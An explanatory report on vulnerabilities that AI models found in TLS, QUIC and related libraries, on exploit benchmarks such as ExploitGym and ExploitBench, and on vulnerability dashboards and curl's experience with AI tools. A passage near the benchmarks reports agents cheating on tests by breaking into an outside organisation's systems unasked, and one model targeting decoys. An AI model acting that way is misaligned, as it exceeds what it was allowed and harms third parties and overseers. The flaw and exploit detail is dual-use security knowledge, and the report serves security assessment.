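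CVE-2026-5466 was a flaw in wolfSSL's implementation of ECCSI, a signature scheme that ties keys to identities. The code did not check that two numbers in the signature were within range. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-KNXJMVYC · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a forged signature could therefore pass for any message and any signer.

CVE-2026-5501 was a flaw in a certificate-checking function that wolfSSL provides for programs written for OpenSSL. In some cases, the function did not check the signature on the last certificate in the chain, the one that identifies the server. wolfSSL's own TLS handshake does not use this function.

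wolfSSL fixed CVE-2026-5501 in April, but the same function in version 5.9.1 still had two other high-severity flaws, CVE-2026-11310 and CVE-2026-11999. Each let it accept a chain that never reached a trusted authority, and both were already in the code when Anthropic ran its search. Mythos Preview may have missed them, or Anthropic may have found them without publishing the fact. Either way, a function in which an AI model has just found a serious flaw is not safe to treat as checked.

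wolfSSL 5.9.2 fixed both, along with two flaws that closely resemble the one in Erlang's TLS client. In CVE-2026-55960, wolfSSL accepted a bare public key in place of a certificate even though the two sides had never agreed to use bare keys. In CVE-2026-55962, a TLS 1.3 server that asked a client to identify itself after the handshake could accept the client's Finished message without a certificate or signature. wolfSSL does not say who found either of these two flaws.

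### Botan and NSS

According to *CVE-2026-34580 Detail*, from the US vulnerability database NVD, a function called certificate_known in the C++ library Botan reported that a certificate was in a store of trusted ones if the store held any certificate with the same name and, where present, the same key identifier, neither of which is secret. In version 3.11.0, the code that checks certificate chains relied on this function, so a server's certificate that shared these details with a trusted root could pass as the root itself.

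Mythos Preview found the flaw, and Wiz's *CVE-2026-34580* dates its disclosure to 7 April 2026. Version 3.11.1 fixed it. The flaw affected only one release, whereas some of the OpenSSL flaws had lasted for decades. It scores 7.5 (High) in CVSS 3.1 and 9.3 (Critical) in CVSS 4.0.

NSS, the library in Firefox, supported 23 TLS extensions, which are optional fields in handshake messages, but had a buffer with room for only 22, as Anthropic's *ANT-2026-1ZNMP148 · nss* (2026) explains. The buffer overflowed only when NSS processed all 23 in one negotiation, which ordinary connections and random inputs would rarely cause. Debian's *CVE-2026-6772* lists Firefox 150 and Thunderbird 150 among the fixed versions.

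Anthropic's *ANT-2026-XKHM3P45 · nss* (2026) describes a second NSS flaw, in the DTLS client. A fuzz target made the client read memory it had already freed, and ASan detected the read. Anthropic records a patch on 16 April.

### Seven bugs in CIRCL

CIRCL, Cloudflare's experimental library of advanced and post-quantum cryptography, contains some of the same building blocks as a TLS library, though it is not one itself. *AI meets Cryptography 1* (Chaliasos and Pham, 2026) reports seven bugs that the security company zkSecurity found in CIRCL with AI, all since fixed. Opus 4.6 found five and GPT-5.3 found one, both with written guidance from the company's experts. The seventh came from zkao, the audit agent that zkSecurity sells. One of the seven had already been reported.

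The first bug was in threshold RSA, which splits a signing key among several people so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign. To calculate each share, the code raised a whole number x to a power i using floating-point arithmetic, which has only 53 bits of precision. The computer silently rounds results above 2^53, or about 9 × 10^15. With x = 20 and i = 16, the correct value is about 6.6 × 10^20, so the share comes out wrong. The program doesn't crash, and the share can look normal until people try to sign with it.

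The most serious bug was a one-line mistake in attribute-based encryption, where a policy such as "doctor and cardiology" determines who can decrypt a file. The mistake broke the access control completely, and Cloudflare rated it Critical. Another bug caused the code for HPKE, an encryption scheme, to accept invalid pre-shared keys. Encrypted Client Hello uses HPKE, but without pre-shared keys.

People at zkSecurity validated each bug before reporting it. Chaliasos and Pham write that the models produced many candidate findings but do not say how many, so readers cannot calculate a false-positive rate. They also report that the current version of zkao can find all seven bugs again. This is weak evidence of what it would find in unfamiliar code, because the company uses bugs like these to develop and test the product.

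### Findings without a reproducer

Anthropic marks at least six of these findings as the result of static analysis, meaning that the model read the code, and as "not yet dynamically reproduced". They are the NSS extension flaw and five wolfSSL findings: the ARIA nonce, the ECCSI signature check, CVE-2026-5479, CVE-2026-5503 and the finding with two CVE numbers. The search procedure that Carlini and colleagues described, by contrast, has the agent run the program to test suspected flaws.

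A model found CVE-2026-5503 by reading the code. According to Anthropic's *ANT-2026-0JRYQPCF · wolfssl/wolfssl*, a client using Encrypted Client Hello measured its opening message, added a server name to it and then wrote the longer message into a buffer of the original size. Finding the error requires following the message through several functions and noticing the order in which they run. The developers accepted and fixed all six flaws, so a clear explanation of a missing check was evidently enough, although a reproducer makes a maintainer's work easier.

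Severity ratings were less consistent. For each finding, Anthropic publishes ratings from Claude, an outside security firm and the maintainer. Three more of these records are Anthropic's *ANT-2026-RSSMAMA7 · wolfssl/wolfssl* on CVE-2026-5479, *ANT-2026-JS5D1Z2X · wolfssl/wolfssl* on the finding with two numbers, and *ANT-2026-87DJGDRB · wolfssl/wolfssl* on CVE-2026-12340.

| Finding | Claude | Outside firm | Maintainer |
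|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5446 | High | High | Medium |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5466 | High | High | High |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5479 | High | High | High |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5503 | High | High | Medium |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-5295 and 6678 | High | High | Medium |
| wolfSSL, CVE-2026-12340 | High | High | Low |
| NSS, CVE-2026-6772 | Medium | Medium | High |
| NSS, DTLS client | Critical | Low | – |

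Claude rated all six wolfSSL findings in the table High, so its ratings would not have helped the developers decide what to fix first. The ratings are all the same partly because Anthropic prioritizes serious flaws when it chooses what to report. Maintainers also know which features people use. wolfSSL rated CVE-2026-12340 Low because it can at worst crash a program, and only in builds that support the Chinese SM2 algorithms.

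Some of the disagreement over severity is within wolfSSL. Anthropic lists the maintainer's rating of CVE-2026-5503 and CVE-2026-5295 as Medium, which matches the advisories on GitHub, but wolfSSL's own list rates both as High. Calif, the outside firm for most of these findings, shares the credit for several of them, so its agreement with Claude is not fully independent.

The models' ratings for CIRCL differed more from Cloudflare's. They rated four of the seven bugs higher than Cloudflare did and one lower. They rated the rounding error Critical, while Cloudflare thought it unlikely to matter in practice and rated it Low. The bug they rated lower was a missing check on combined signatures, which they called Medium and Cloudflare called High.

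### QUIC and HTTP/3

Few AI-found flaws in QUIC code are publicly documented. The clearest example from Mythos Preview is CVE-2026-5479, which affected QUIC connections in wolfSSL that used the cipher ChaCha20-Poly1305. When decrypting a packet, the receiver must calculate the authentication tag and compare it with the one that arrived. wolfSSL's code instead overwrote the received tag with the calculated one and reported success without comparing them. The AES-GCM branch of the same function did compare the tags. Someone able to modify the traffic could have made wolfSSL accept altered packets as genuine. Ordinary TLS connections in wolfSSL use different code and were not affected.

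The other public cases are the HAProxy flaw that a researcher found by questioning Claude Code, the version error in kwik, and at least two QUIC flaws in OpenSSL, one found by AISLE and one by Trail of Bits with OpenAI. These bring the total to at least five, though the kwik error was non-compliance with no known security impact. None of the vulnerability identifiers Anthropic has published is for a standalone QUIC library, but most of its findings are still confidential. By comparison, researchers at Ruhr University Bochum used a conventional framework to find ten vulnerabilities in QUIC servers, and MerCuriuzz found 14 logic flaws through differential testing.

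In October 2026 the security firm FoxIO disclosed flaws in QPACK, the method HTTP/3 uses to compress web request headers. A server should limit the unpacked size of the headers. The Hacker News' *New QPACK Flaws Can Crash HTTP/3 Servers* (2026) reports that seven of the ten HTTP/3 implementations FoxIO tested limited only the compressed size or applied the limit too late, so a small request could fill a server's memory. In FoxIO's test of quic-go, a megabyte of compressed headers took up about 15 megabytes of memory. quic-go fixed the flaw in version 0.57.0, Cloudflare's quiche in 0.29.3, LiteSpeed's lsquic in 4.9.0, and the network analyser Wireshark in 4.6.2 and 4.4.12.

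The Hacker News does not mention AI in connection with FoxIO's work, so the QPACK flaws should not count as AI finds. OpenAI's Codex had found a similar attack four months earlier by combining two techniques known for a decade (Luong, Phan and Lam, 2026, *Codex Discovered a Hidden HTTP/2 Bomb*). That attack targeted header compression in HTTP/2, which runs over ordinary TLS instead of QUIC.

### How many were logic flaws

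Fifteen of the 22 AI findings in these four libraries are logic flaws, the kind that fuzzers seldom catch.

| Library | Findings | Logic flaws | Memory-safety flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| wolfSSL | 12 | 7 | 5 |
| Botan | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NSS | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| CIRCL | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 22 | 15 | 7 |

The total mixes different searches, and CIRCL is written in Go, which prevents most memory errors. wolfSSL 5.9.1 allows a fairer comparison because everyone was searching the same C code. Its announcement lists 22 CVEs. wolfSSL credits nine of them to Anthropic or to Calif with Claude, and seven of those are logic flaws. Only two of the 13 from everyone else are clearly logic flaws, and one more could be classified either way.

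Some of the other 13 may also have come from AI, since wolfSSL's release announcement mentions many good AI-assisted reports without identifying them. The contrast is therefore not strictly between AI and human work. Results also depend on how people use a model. In 2025 the testing company Code Intelligence had AI write fuzz tests for wolfSSL. *AI-automated Fuzzing Uncovers Two More Vulnerabilities in wolfSSL* (Samarin) reports that they found two memory errors, as one would expect from fuzzing.

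Conventional tests can catch many of these logic flaws once someone thinks of the right case. When wolfSSL fixed CVE-2026-5479, it added a test that supplies a forged tag and requires decryption to fail. The old test used only a correct tag, so the faulty code passed.

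## Evidence that agents can build exploits

Maintainers can fix a flaw without knowing whether it can be exploited, but an attacker needs a working exploit. How hard an exploit is to build depends mainly on the kind of flaw.

A memory-safety flaw usually gives an attacker one small forbidden action, such as writing a few bytes past the end of a buffer. Often the only immediate effect is a crash. To take over the program, the attacker has to turn that action into control of the program's memory and then into the ability to run code, and modern systems make each step harder. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) moves code and data to unpredictable places each time a program starts. Stack canaries are secret values that reveal when the stack has been corrupted. A sandbox limits what an attacker can reach after taking over one part of a program. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*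 (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for these reasons, an input that triggers a flaw does not show that an attacker could do harm with it.

None of these defences helps against a logic flaw in certificate checking, because a client that accepts a counterfeit certificate has intact memory and runs normally. The attacker needs only the counterfeit and a position on the network between client and server. With Erlang's client, the attacker did not need a certificate.

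### An exploit for wolfSSL

The direct evidence for a TLS library is an exploit for CVE-2026-5194, a flaw that let wolfSSL accept signatures over digests that were too short. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May, six weeks after the fix, that Mythos Preview had built the exploit, which would let an attacker forge certificates and, for example, host a fake website for a bank.

Anthropic's announcement describes the outcome but not which build of wolfSSL the model attacked, how long the work took, how many attempts failed or whether a person helped. Anthropic promised a full technical analysis in the following weeks. wolfSSL confirms that Anthropic's findings were real but does not mention an exploit, so there is stronger evidence for the flaw than for the exploit.

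The bank example also makes the danger to ordinary web users look greater than it was. Chrome and Firefox use other TLS libraries, so this flaw would not make either browser trust the fake site. The flaw exposed client devices and programs that use the affected builds of wolfSSL. A fake server could, for example, send instructions to a router or a car, or collect its data.

CISA rated the flaw's technical impact "total" but judged that attackers could not easily automate its use (reproduced in GCVE, 2026). According to Wiz, there was no public exploit code and no confirmed attack when wolfSSL disclosed the flaw. Wiz also lists an EPSS score of about 0.035%, which is the estimated chance that attackers will use the flaw in the next 30 days. Both assessments came before Anthropic announced its exploit, and neither could reflect an exploit that a company or an attacker kept private.

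No other AI-built exploit for a TLS or QUIC library appears to be public, apart from inputs that crash a program or exhaust its resources. There also appears to be no public report of an attack on a flaw that AI found in one of these libraries. The lack of reports is weak evidence that no such attack has happened, because a client that accepts a counterfeit shows no sign of trouble.

### Firefox, open-source programs and Linux

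Far more evidence comes from software other than TLS and QUIC libraries. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published three tests that compare Mythos Preview with earlier models or show how far it gets on its own.

In the Firefox test, the models tried to exploit flaws that Opus 4.6 had found in the browser's JavaScript engine and Mozilla had already patched. Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got partway in 29 more attempts.

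The 181 successes came from very few flaws. *Firefox 147*, a summary of the test in Anthropic's system card, reports that Mythos Preview used four distinct flaws. It gives an overall success rate of 84%, which is consistent with 210 full and partial successes in 250 attempts. The 181 full successes would then be 72% of attempts. Without the two easiest flaws, the rate of full success fell to 4.4%.

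The test environment also lacked Firefox's sandbox and some of its other security features. When Anthropic first described Opus 4.6's exploits, it called them "crude" and said they worked only without those protections. Mythos Preview's results come from a repeat of that experiment, so they show a large improvement over Opus 4.6 but not 181 ways to take over a user's computer.

A broader test covered roughly 7,000 entry points in about 1,000 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz. Carlini and colleagues graded the worst crash on a five-tier scale, from a basic crash to full control over which instructions the program runs next. Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Sonnet 4.6, each reached the third tier once. Mythos Preview reached the fifth tier on ten fully patched targets, so it had to find each flaw before exploiting it. It succeeded in only about 1 in 700 runs, but it had a single run at each entry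 point.

The third test used known flaws in the Linux kernel. Mythos Preview received a list of 100 from 2024 and 2025 and picked 40 that looked exploitable. It tried to write an exploit for each that would give an ordinary user full control of the machine, and more than half of these attempts worked without human help. The model may have seen descriptions of these flaws in training, but Carlini and colleagues doubt that this explains the result, because the model wrote equally sophisticated exploits for previously unknown flaws.

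Those Linux exploits require an account on the machine, whereas attacks on a TLS server come over the network. In several thousand scans of Linux, Mythos Preview found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but the kernel's layers of defence stopped it from exploiting any of them. It did find and exploit a 17-year-old flaw, CVE-2026-4747, in the file-sharing server of FreeBSD, another operating system. The flaw gave full control to anyone who could reach the server, and the usual defences did not cover that piece of code.

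### Two public benchmarks

Anthropic designed and ran those tests itself. In May 2026, university researchers released two benchmarks that let outsiders run similar tests, although Anthropic still ran the Mythos Preview trials on both.

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 real flaws, now patched. The agent receives the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it, and has two hours to build an exploit. To succeed, it must retrieve a secret accessible only by running code without permission. Another agent then checks that the exploit used the intended flaw. The researchers first ran every task with the standard defences off, then repeated the successful ones with them on.

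| Software | Flaws | Mythos Preview, defences off | Defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | Defences on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programs such as FFmpeg and OpenSSL | 520 | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine | 185 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 898 | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The defences stopped 71% of Mythos Preview's exploits and 82% of GPT-5.5's. Some failures may involve flaws that nobody could exploit, since the researchers did not have a working exploit for every task. The two-hour limit also reduced the number of exploits Mythos Preview found. When given six hours, it kept finding new ones, whereas Opus 4.6 made almost no progress after the first 30 minutes.

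With GPT-5.5 and the defences off, the cost per exploit was about $259, because runs cost $34.55 on average and only 120 of 898 succeeded ($34.55 × 898/120). Successful runs cost about $23 on average.

Agents also took control through flaws other than the one they had been given. Mythos Preview did this in 69 tasks and GPT-5.5 in 90. In most of the cases the researchers examined, the agent had noticed a more useful flaw nearby while studying the one it had been given.

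*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) uses only 41 flaws, all in V8, but leaves every normal defence on. The agent receives the patch and has 300 turns, each with one tool call. Software checks which of 16 capabilities the agent achieves, from reaching the faulty code to running code of the attacker's choice. Mythos Preview exploited 18 of the 41 flaws to run its own code. Eight publicly available models could routinely reach the faulty code and cause crashes, but of these only GPT-5.5 ran its own code, on a single flaw and with OpenAI's own agent software.

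### Newer models and the UK institute's tests

By September, the strongest model, GPT-6 Astra, had a perfect score on ExploitBench, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Because Astra might have seen the flaws used in that test during training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 V8 flaws disclosed between June and August. On the second test, Astra ran its own code far more often than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. These results are for a restricted-access version, not the default product.

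Astra is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. According to the OpenAI system card, this rating means that the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop exploits across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

The security company Irregular worked with OpenAI to test Astra on current software and hardware with no planted flaws. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 39% of the hard ones and none of the "elite" ones. Irregular concludes that Astra did not succeed against fully hardened targets, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of a hardened browser. The two teams may have meant different things by "hardened", but neither published enough detail to tell.

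According to Anthropic's system card, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 match or exceed Mythos 5, an earlier successor to Mythos Preview, across the company's cybersecurity tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, estimates how long an expert would need for each of a set of hacking tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes with 80% reliability. Experts' times are only a rough guide to how difficult a task is for a model. *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*, from Help Net Security, reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of task models could complete at this reliability was doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend. AISI also tests models on two simulated attacks on whole computer networks, and found that a later version of Mythos Preview was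 the first model to complete both.

Agents can also cheat on such tests, sometimes by attacking systems outside them. OpenAI says that agents running ExploitGym compromised another organisation's systems in what it calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models. The incident shows that an agent can break into a real system without being asked to. OpenAI later set up decoys around the hardest ExploitGym tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys in 56% of tests when run without its usual safeguards, whereas Astra never did. A high score is therefore meaningful only if someone has checked how the agent got it.

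### Open-weight models

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can refuse requests or close accounts. It loses that control when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, because anyone with enough computing power can run a copy.

In July 2026, UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 could not exploit any of the 41 ExploitBench flaws to run its own code, whereas the best models did so for about 20. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, but nobody was defending the network. Its safeguards did not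 stop it from trying to develop exploits.

Three weeks later, the Chinese company Z.ai announced GLM-5.3. It delayed releasing the weights by two weeks because of the model's ability to exploit flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking…* (2026). The weights are now public. The table gives the scores from Z.ai's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which used 869 of the ExploitGym tasks. The best-scoring model in the table is Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Its weights are not public.

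| Model | ExploitBench score | ExploitGym exploits in 2 hours | In 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24.4% | 29 | 39 |
| Kimi K3 | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Mythos 5 | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |

The ExploitBench score averages all the capabilities on the ladder, so GLM-5.3 did not necessarily exploit half of the flaws. Kimi K3, for example, scored 32% without completing an exploit. The ExploitGym figures are easier to interpret. GLM-5.3 succeeded on 12% of tasks in two hours, close to the 13% that Wang and colleagues measured for GPT-5.5 in May and below Mythos Preview's 17%. The comparison is rough because Z.ai ran its own test and adjusted the time limit for each model's speed. Still, Wang and colleagues had recorded only four successes for GLM-5.1, so the GLM models have improved greatly.

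Government tests also suggest that open models are close behind closed models. CAISI (2026) judged that GLM-5.2, released in June, had similar cyber abilities to Opus 4.6, released in February. In UK AISI's 2025 tests, open models were six to ten months behind. But UK AISI warned that the smaller gap was not enough to tell whether open models would repeat the sudden jump that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.3's figures suggest that it has now come close to GPT-5.5, at least at building exploits from known flaws.

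### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October 2026, security officials in several countries warned of two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs on nearly 70% of websites. Both flaws had existed for decades, and an attacker could use them to take control of a web server without a password. *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* (Sabin, 2026) reports that researchers found them partly with an OpenAI model, and that OpenAI credits its model with a role in discovering one of the two. Some site owners took their sites offline until they could install the patch, and Wikipedia did so for certain services.

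Researchers at the security company Wiz said that proving the flaws exploitable had taken "an exceptionally complex chain of steps". Sabin does not say how much of that chain the model built, so the case is clearer evidence of AI-assisted discovery than of an AI-built exploit. Two days later, *The AI-Discovered Bug That Could Have Become a Cybersecurity Disaster* (Booth, 2026) reported that details had leaked online and that attempted attacks had surged. These attempts may not have succeeded, and the attackers may not have used AI. But the attempts began within two days of disclosure, and the same could happen with a serious flaw in a TLS library.

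### From browsers and kernels to protocol libraries

For memory-safety flaws, the results on browsers and kernels probably overstate what an agent could do to a TLS server, because an attacker can only send messages to the server. A browser attacker can run a script inside the browser, and a kernel attacker already has a program running on the machine, so both can observe the target and adjust it many times before the final step.

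The 520 ordinary programs in ExploitGym are a closer match, and some come from OpenSSL. With the defences on, Mythos Preview exploited 25 of the 520, or about 5%. Wang and colleagues do not report results by project, so it is unclear from the paper whether any of the 25 was in OpenSSL. The agents had the exact program they were attacking and could reset it after a failed attempt. On a real server, the attacker may not know which build is running, and a failed attempt can crash the server and alert its owner. Newer models would probably exceed 5%, but the failed attempts on Linux over the network are a reason not to assume they would do as well against a well-defended server.

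ExploitGym and ExploitBench require the agent to run code, so attacks that only crash a server or exhaust its memory do not count. These attacks are much easier, and they were the only kind that the nine flaws in OpenSSL's connection code from the advisories of September 2025 to August 2026 allowed. If the attacker's goal is to take a server offline, a reproducer that works over the network is most of an exploit. An agent that can find and reproduce such a flaw needs little of the skill that the two benchmarks measure.

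The two benchmarks provide even less evidence about logic flaws in certificate checking, and low scores on them would not show that agents can't exploit such flaws. Neither tests whether an agent can impersonate a server, and the defences that stopped most of the ExploitGym attacks have no effect on a forged certificate. Better evidence comes from smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain, where the flaw is often a mistake in the program's rules. Cheng and colleagues tested models on 12 contracts that attackers had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. With up to eight attempts at each, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 in simulation and took the equivalent of $35 million.

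Anyone can send a transaction to a smart contract, but an attacker with a forged certificate must get between the client and the server to use it, for example by controlling a Wi-Fi network, a router or part of an internet provider's equipment. The wolfSSL exploit supplied the forged certificate, and Anthropic did not say in its announcement that the model also had to get between a client and a server.

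## Outside counts and comparisons of tools

The flaws that AI models have found in TLS libraries are a small part of the totals that AI companies publish. Anthropic's public dashboard covers open-source software of all kinds and has a separate count for each stage between a model's first suspicion and a patch. On 2 November 2026, Anthropic gave these figures:

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 |
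| Candidates that outside security firms reviewed | 6,376 |
| Candidates that the firms judged valid | 6,009 |
| Reports to maintainers after outside review | 1,862 |
| Reports to maintainers without outside review | 3,225 |
| All reports to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Reports that maintainers acknowledged | 3,635 |
| Patched flaws | 629 |

Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Six outside firms try to reproduce the candidates they receive and decide which are real. They judged 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed to be valid.

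### What "valid" means

A valid finding is a real bug, but the maintainer may not want to fix it. The count includes bugs that someone had already reported, bugs in code that attackers can rarely reach, and bugs outside what the project tries to protect against. The firms decide whether a finding is valid before the maintainer has seen the report. Anthropic itself considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, although patches take a long time to arrive.

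The firms had reviewed only 17% of the candidates, and Anthropic, which gives priority to severe flaws, did not choose those at random. Claude had rated 77% of the 1,868 reviewed findings in the dashboard's severity comparison High or Critical. If severe findings also tend to come with the clearest evidence, such as a crash that ASan confirms, the remaining candidates may include more false ones. Based on the dashboard's figures, the valid share of all candidates could be anywhere from 16% (6,009 of 37,966), if every unreviewed candidate is false, to 99%, if every one is real.

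The 94.2% also does not apply to most of the reports that maintainers received. Anthropic sent 63% of them directly, sometimes because a maintainer had asked for unreviewed findings, and warns that these may contain false positives.

The firms had also judged 4,147 other findings valid, but Anthropic had not reported these after the review. Some are duplicates, but Anthropic says that many confirmed bugs are waiting because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them. When the dashboard opened on 22 May, it showed 23,019 candidates and 1,596 reports, which left about 21,400 candidates unreported. By November, that number had risen to about 32,900, because the models added about 91 candidates a day while maintainers received about 21 reports a day. At that rate of reporting, the rest would take over four years even if the models found nothing more, though many candidates will turn out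 not to deserve a report.

Even the totals for completed reports can fall. Three were lower in November than in October, mainly because Anthropic discovered that many of its reports described the same bugs.

### What outsiders could count

In April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, searched every record in the public CVE catalogue for Anthropic's name to identify its findings (Garrity, 2026, *Tracking CVEs Attributed to Anthropic Researchers and Project Glasswing*). The name appeared in 75 records. Of these, 35 concerned flaws in Anthropic's own tools or in products that connect to them, and 40 credited Anthropic's researchers or their partners with a discovery. Of those 40 discoveries, 28 were in Firefox, nine in wolfSSL, and one each in OpenSSL, FreeBSD and the web server NGINX.

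Project Glasswing is Anthropic's programme for giving selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview. Garrity could explicitly tie only one CVE to it, the flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing server. The count is low partly because some credits don't mention the programme. Those for the wolfSSL flaws that Mythos Preview found, for example, name Anthropic, Calif or Claude but not Glasswing. Many other findings were still secret in April.

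By November the dashboard counted 230 CVE records, but this total can't be compared with the earlier count of one for Glasswing, because the dashboard includes findings from every Claude model, whether or not a credit mentions Glasswing. It lists only 95 of the 230 by number, because the others are still confidential or awaiting publication. Sixteen of the 95 are in TLS libraries: 13 in wolfSSL and one each in OpenSSL, Botan and NSS. The public list also omits 29 of the 40 CVEs that Garrity had found, including all 28 in Firefox, so it is not a full record of what Claude has found.

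Garrity (2026) returned to the figures in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, when Glasswing was nearly five months old. The dashboard then reported 421 patched findings, but its ledger, which lists individual findings and their status, showed only 202 as fixed. Garrity also noted 245 withdrawn entries and questioned the true-positive rate, then 91.4%. The withdrawals are weak grounds for doubting that rate, because Anthropic withdraws an entry if it retracts the finding, but also if the finding duplicates a known issue or if an edit gives it a new entry.

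Garrity's comparison of severity ratings is more damaging. Among findings that both Claude and the maintainer had rated, Claude rated 91.5% High or Critical, while maintainers rated only 51.3% that high. The outside firms' ratings were much closer to Claude's. They matched Claude's exactly on 88% of findings in the November figures, although the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 Critical ratings.

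Reported flaws in the wider CVE catalogue have risen sharply, but the catalogue does not show how much of the rise AI caused. The research organisation Epoch AI (2026) finds that new vulnerability reports jumped at about the time Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, but warns that reporting practices vary a lot. In *The First CVE Wave*, Garrity reports that CVEs had risen by 563% for Chrome and 157% for Mozilla in the year to date, and says that AI does not necessarily account for all of the increase. In an August interview with the podcast Open Source Security (2026), Garrity said that the number of vulnerabilities attackers exploit was not growing from year to year. That count includes only attacks that someone has noticed.

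### Several tools on one program

The curl project allows a better comparison of tools because several AI tools have searched its code and the same small team has judged all their reports. Curl is a program and library for transferring data, and it relies on OpenSSL, wolfSSL or another library for TLS. It has about 176,000 lines of C code and more than 20 billion installations.

The curl team was slow to welcome AI. The project used to pay a bounty for vulnerability reports, which attracted a flood of false ones written with AI, and it stopped paying at the end of January 2026 (Stenberg, *curl security moves again*, 2026). Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, was still complaining about poor reports early in the year, according to heise online's *Mythos finds a security vulnerability in curl*. His *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) describes a "high quality chaos" of useful reports starting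 around March.

The table shows what happened when AI companies' tools searched curl after that.

| Date in 2026 | Tool | Claimed vulnerabilities | Confirmed by curl |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Mythos Preview | 5 | 1 |
| 24 August | Mythos and OpenAI's Codex Security | 0 | 0 |
| Late August | AISLE | 29 | at least 6 |
| November | Anthropic's OSS Scanner | 45 | 5 |

*Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, May 2026) describes a report Stenberg received that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. After several hours of work, the curl team accepted one and rated it Low. Of the other four, three were behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The report also listed about 20 bugs that it did not call vulnerabilities, and hardly any of these were false positives.

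Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was mainly marketing. Earlier AI tools, chiefly AISLE, ZeroPath and Codex Security, had led to between 200 and 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, and probably a dozen or more CVEs. But Stenberg acknowledges that those tools searched first, when there were more easy bugs to find. The May scan was also a limited test of the model. Someone with access ran it on curl's behalf, and according to the report, agents read the source and then checked each suspected bug by rereading the code. In the procedure Carlini and colleagues described, agents also run the program.

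Stenberg still considers AI tools much better than older code analysers. They flag code that contradicts its own comments or a protocol's specification, and they can check configurations that the team cannot run. Curl's next release, in June, fixed 18 vulnerabilities, one of them 25 years old. AISLE had found six of them, according to *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (Paganini, 2026).

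### Six to zero

curl's maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July so that they could rest. They expected a flood when they reopened, but only seven reports arrived in the first week, one of them a real vulnerability, as Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] August 8, 2026*, told the project's followers.

On 24 August, Stenberg wrote on Mastodon that three CVEs were waiting for the next release, that Mythos could find nothing more and that Codex Security's list was empty. AISLE then ran its own system. The next day Stenberg posted a tally of 29 reports for AISLE and none for Mythos. Six of AISLE's reports became CVEs in curl 8.22.0, released on 2 September, all rated Low. *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero* (Fort, 2026), which AISLE published to promote its product, is the source for these posts and dates. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the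 stable releases of Linux, replied to Stenberg that the same was happening with Linux.

Six confirmed out of 29 (21%) is not a reliable measure of AISLE's success rate. By Fort's dates, three of the six reached curl on 26 and 27 August, after Stenberg had posted the figure of 29. The curl team had also paused its reviews to prepare the release. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] September 5, 2026*, wrote that most of the remaining queue came from AISLE and that some of the queued reports were certainly real vulnerabilities.

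Four of the six CVEs concern how curl uses TLS libraries and certificates. In one, curl using OpenSSL could bypass "pinning", a setting that makes a client accept only a particular key from a server. In another, curl built with wolfSSL could use a stored set of trusted authorities where the application had supplied its own check. The May report on Mythos's scan listed the certificate-checking code for every TLS library as covered, so the scan missed these flaws unless the developers introduced them after May.

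This is good evidence that code can still have flaws after one AI tool finds none, but much weaker evidence that AISLE's system is better. AISLE had been searching curl since before April, so its earlier searches may have missed the same flaws. It has not said what the August search cost or which models it used.

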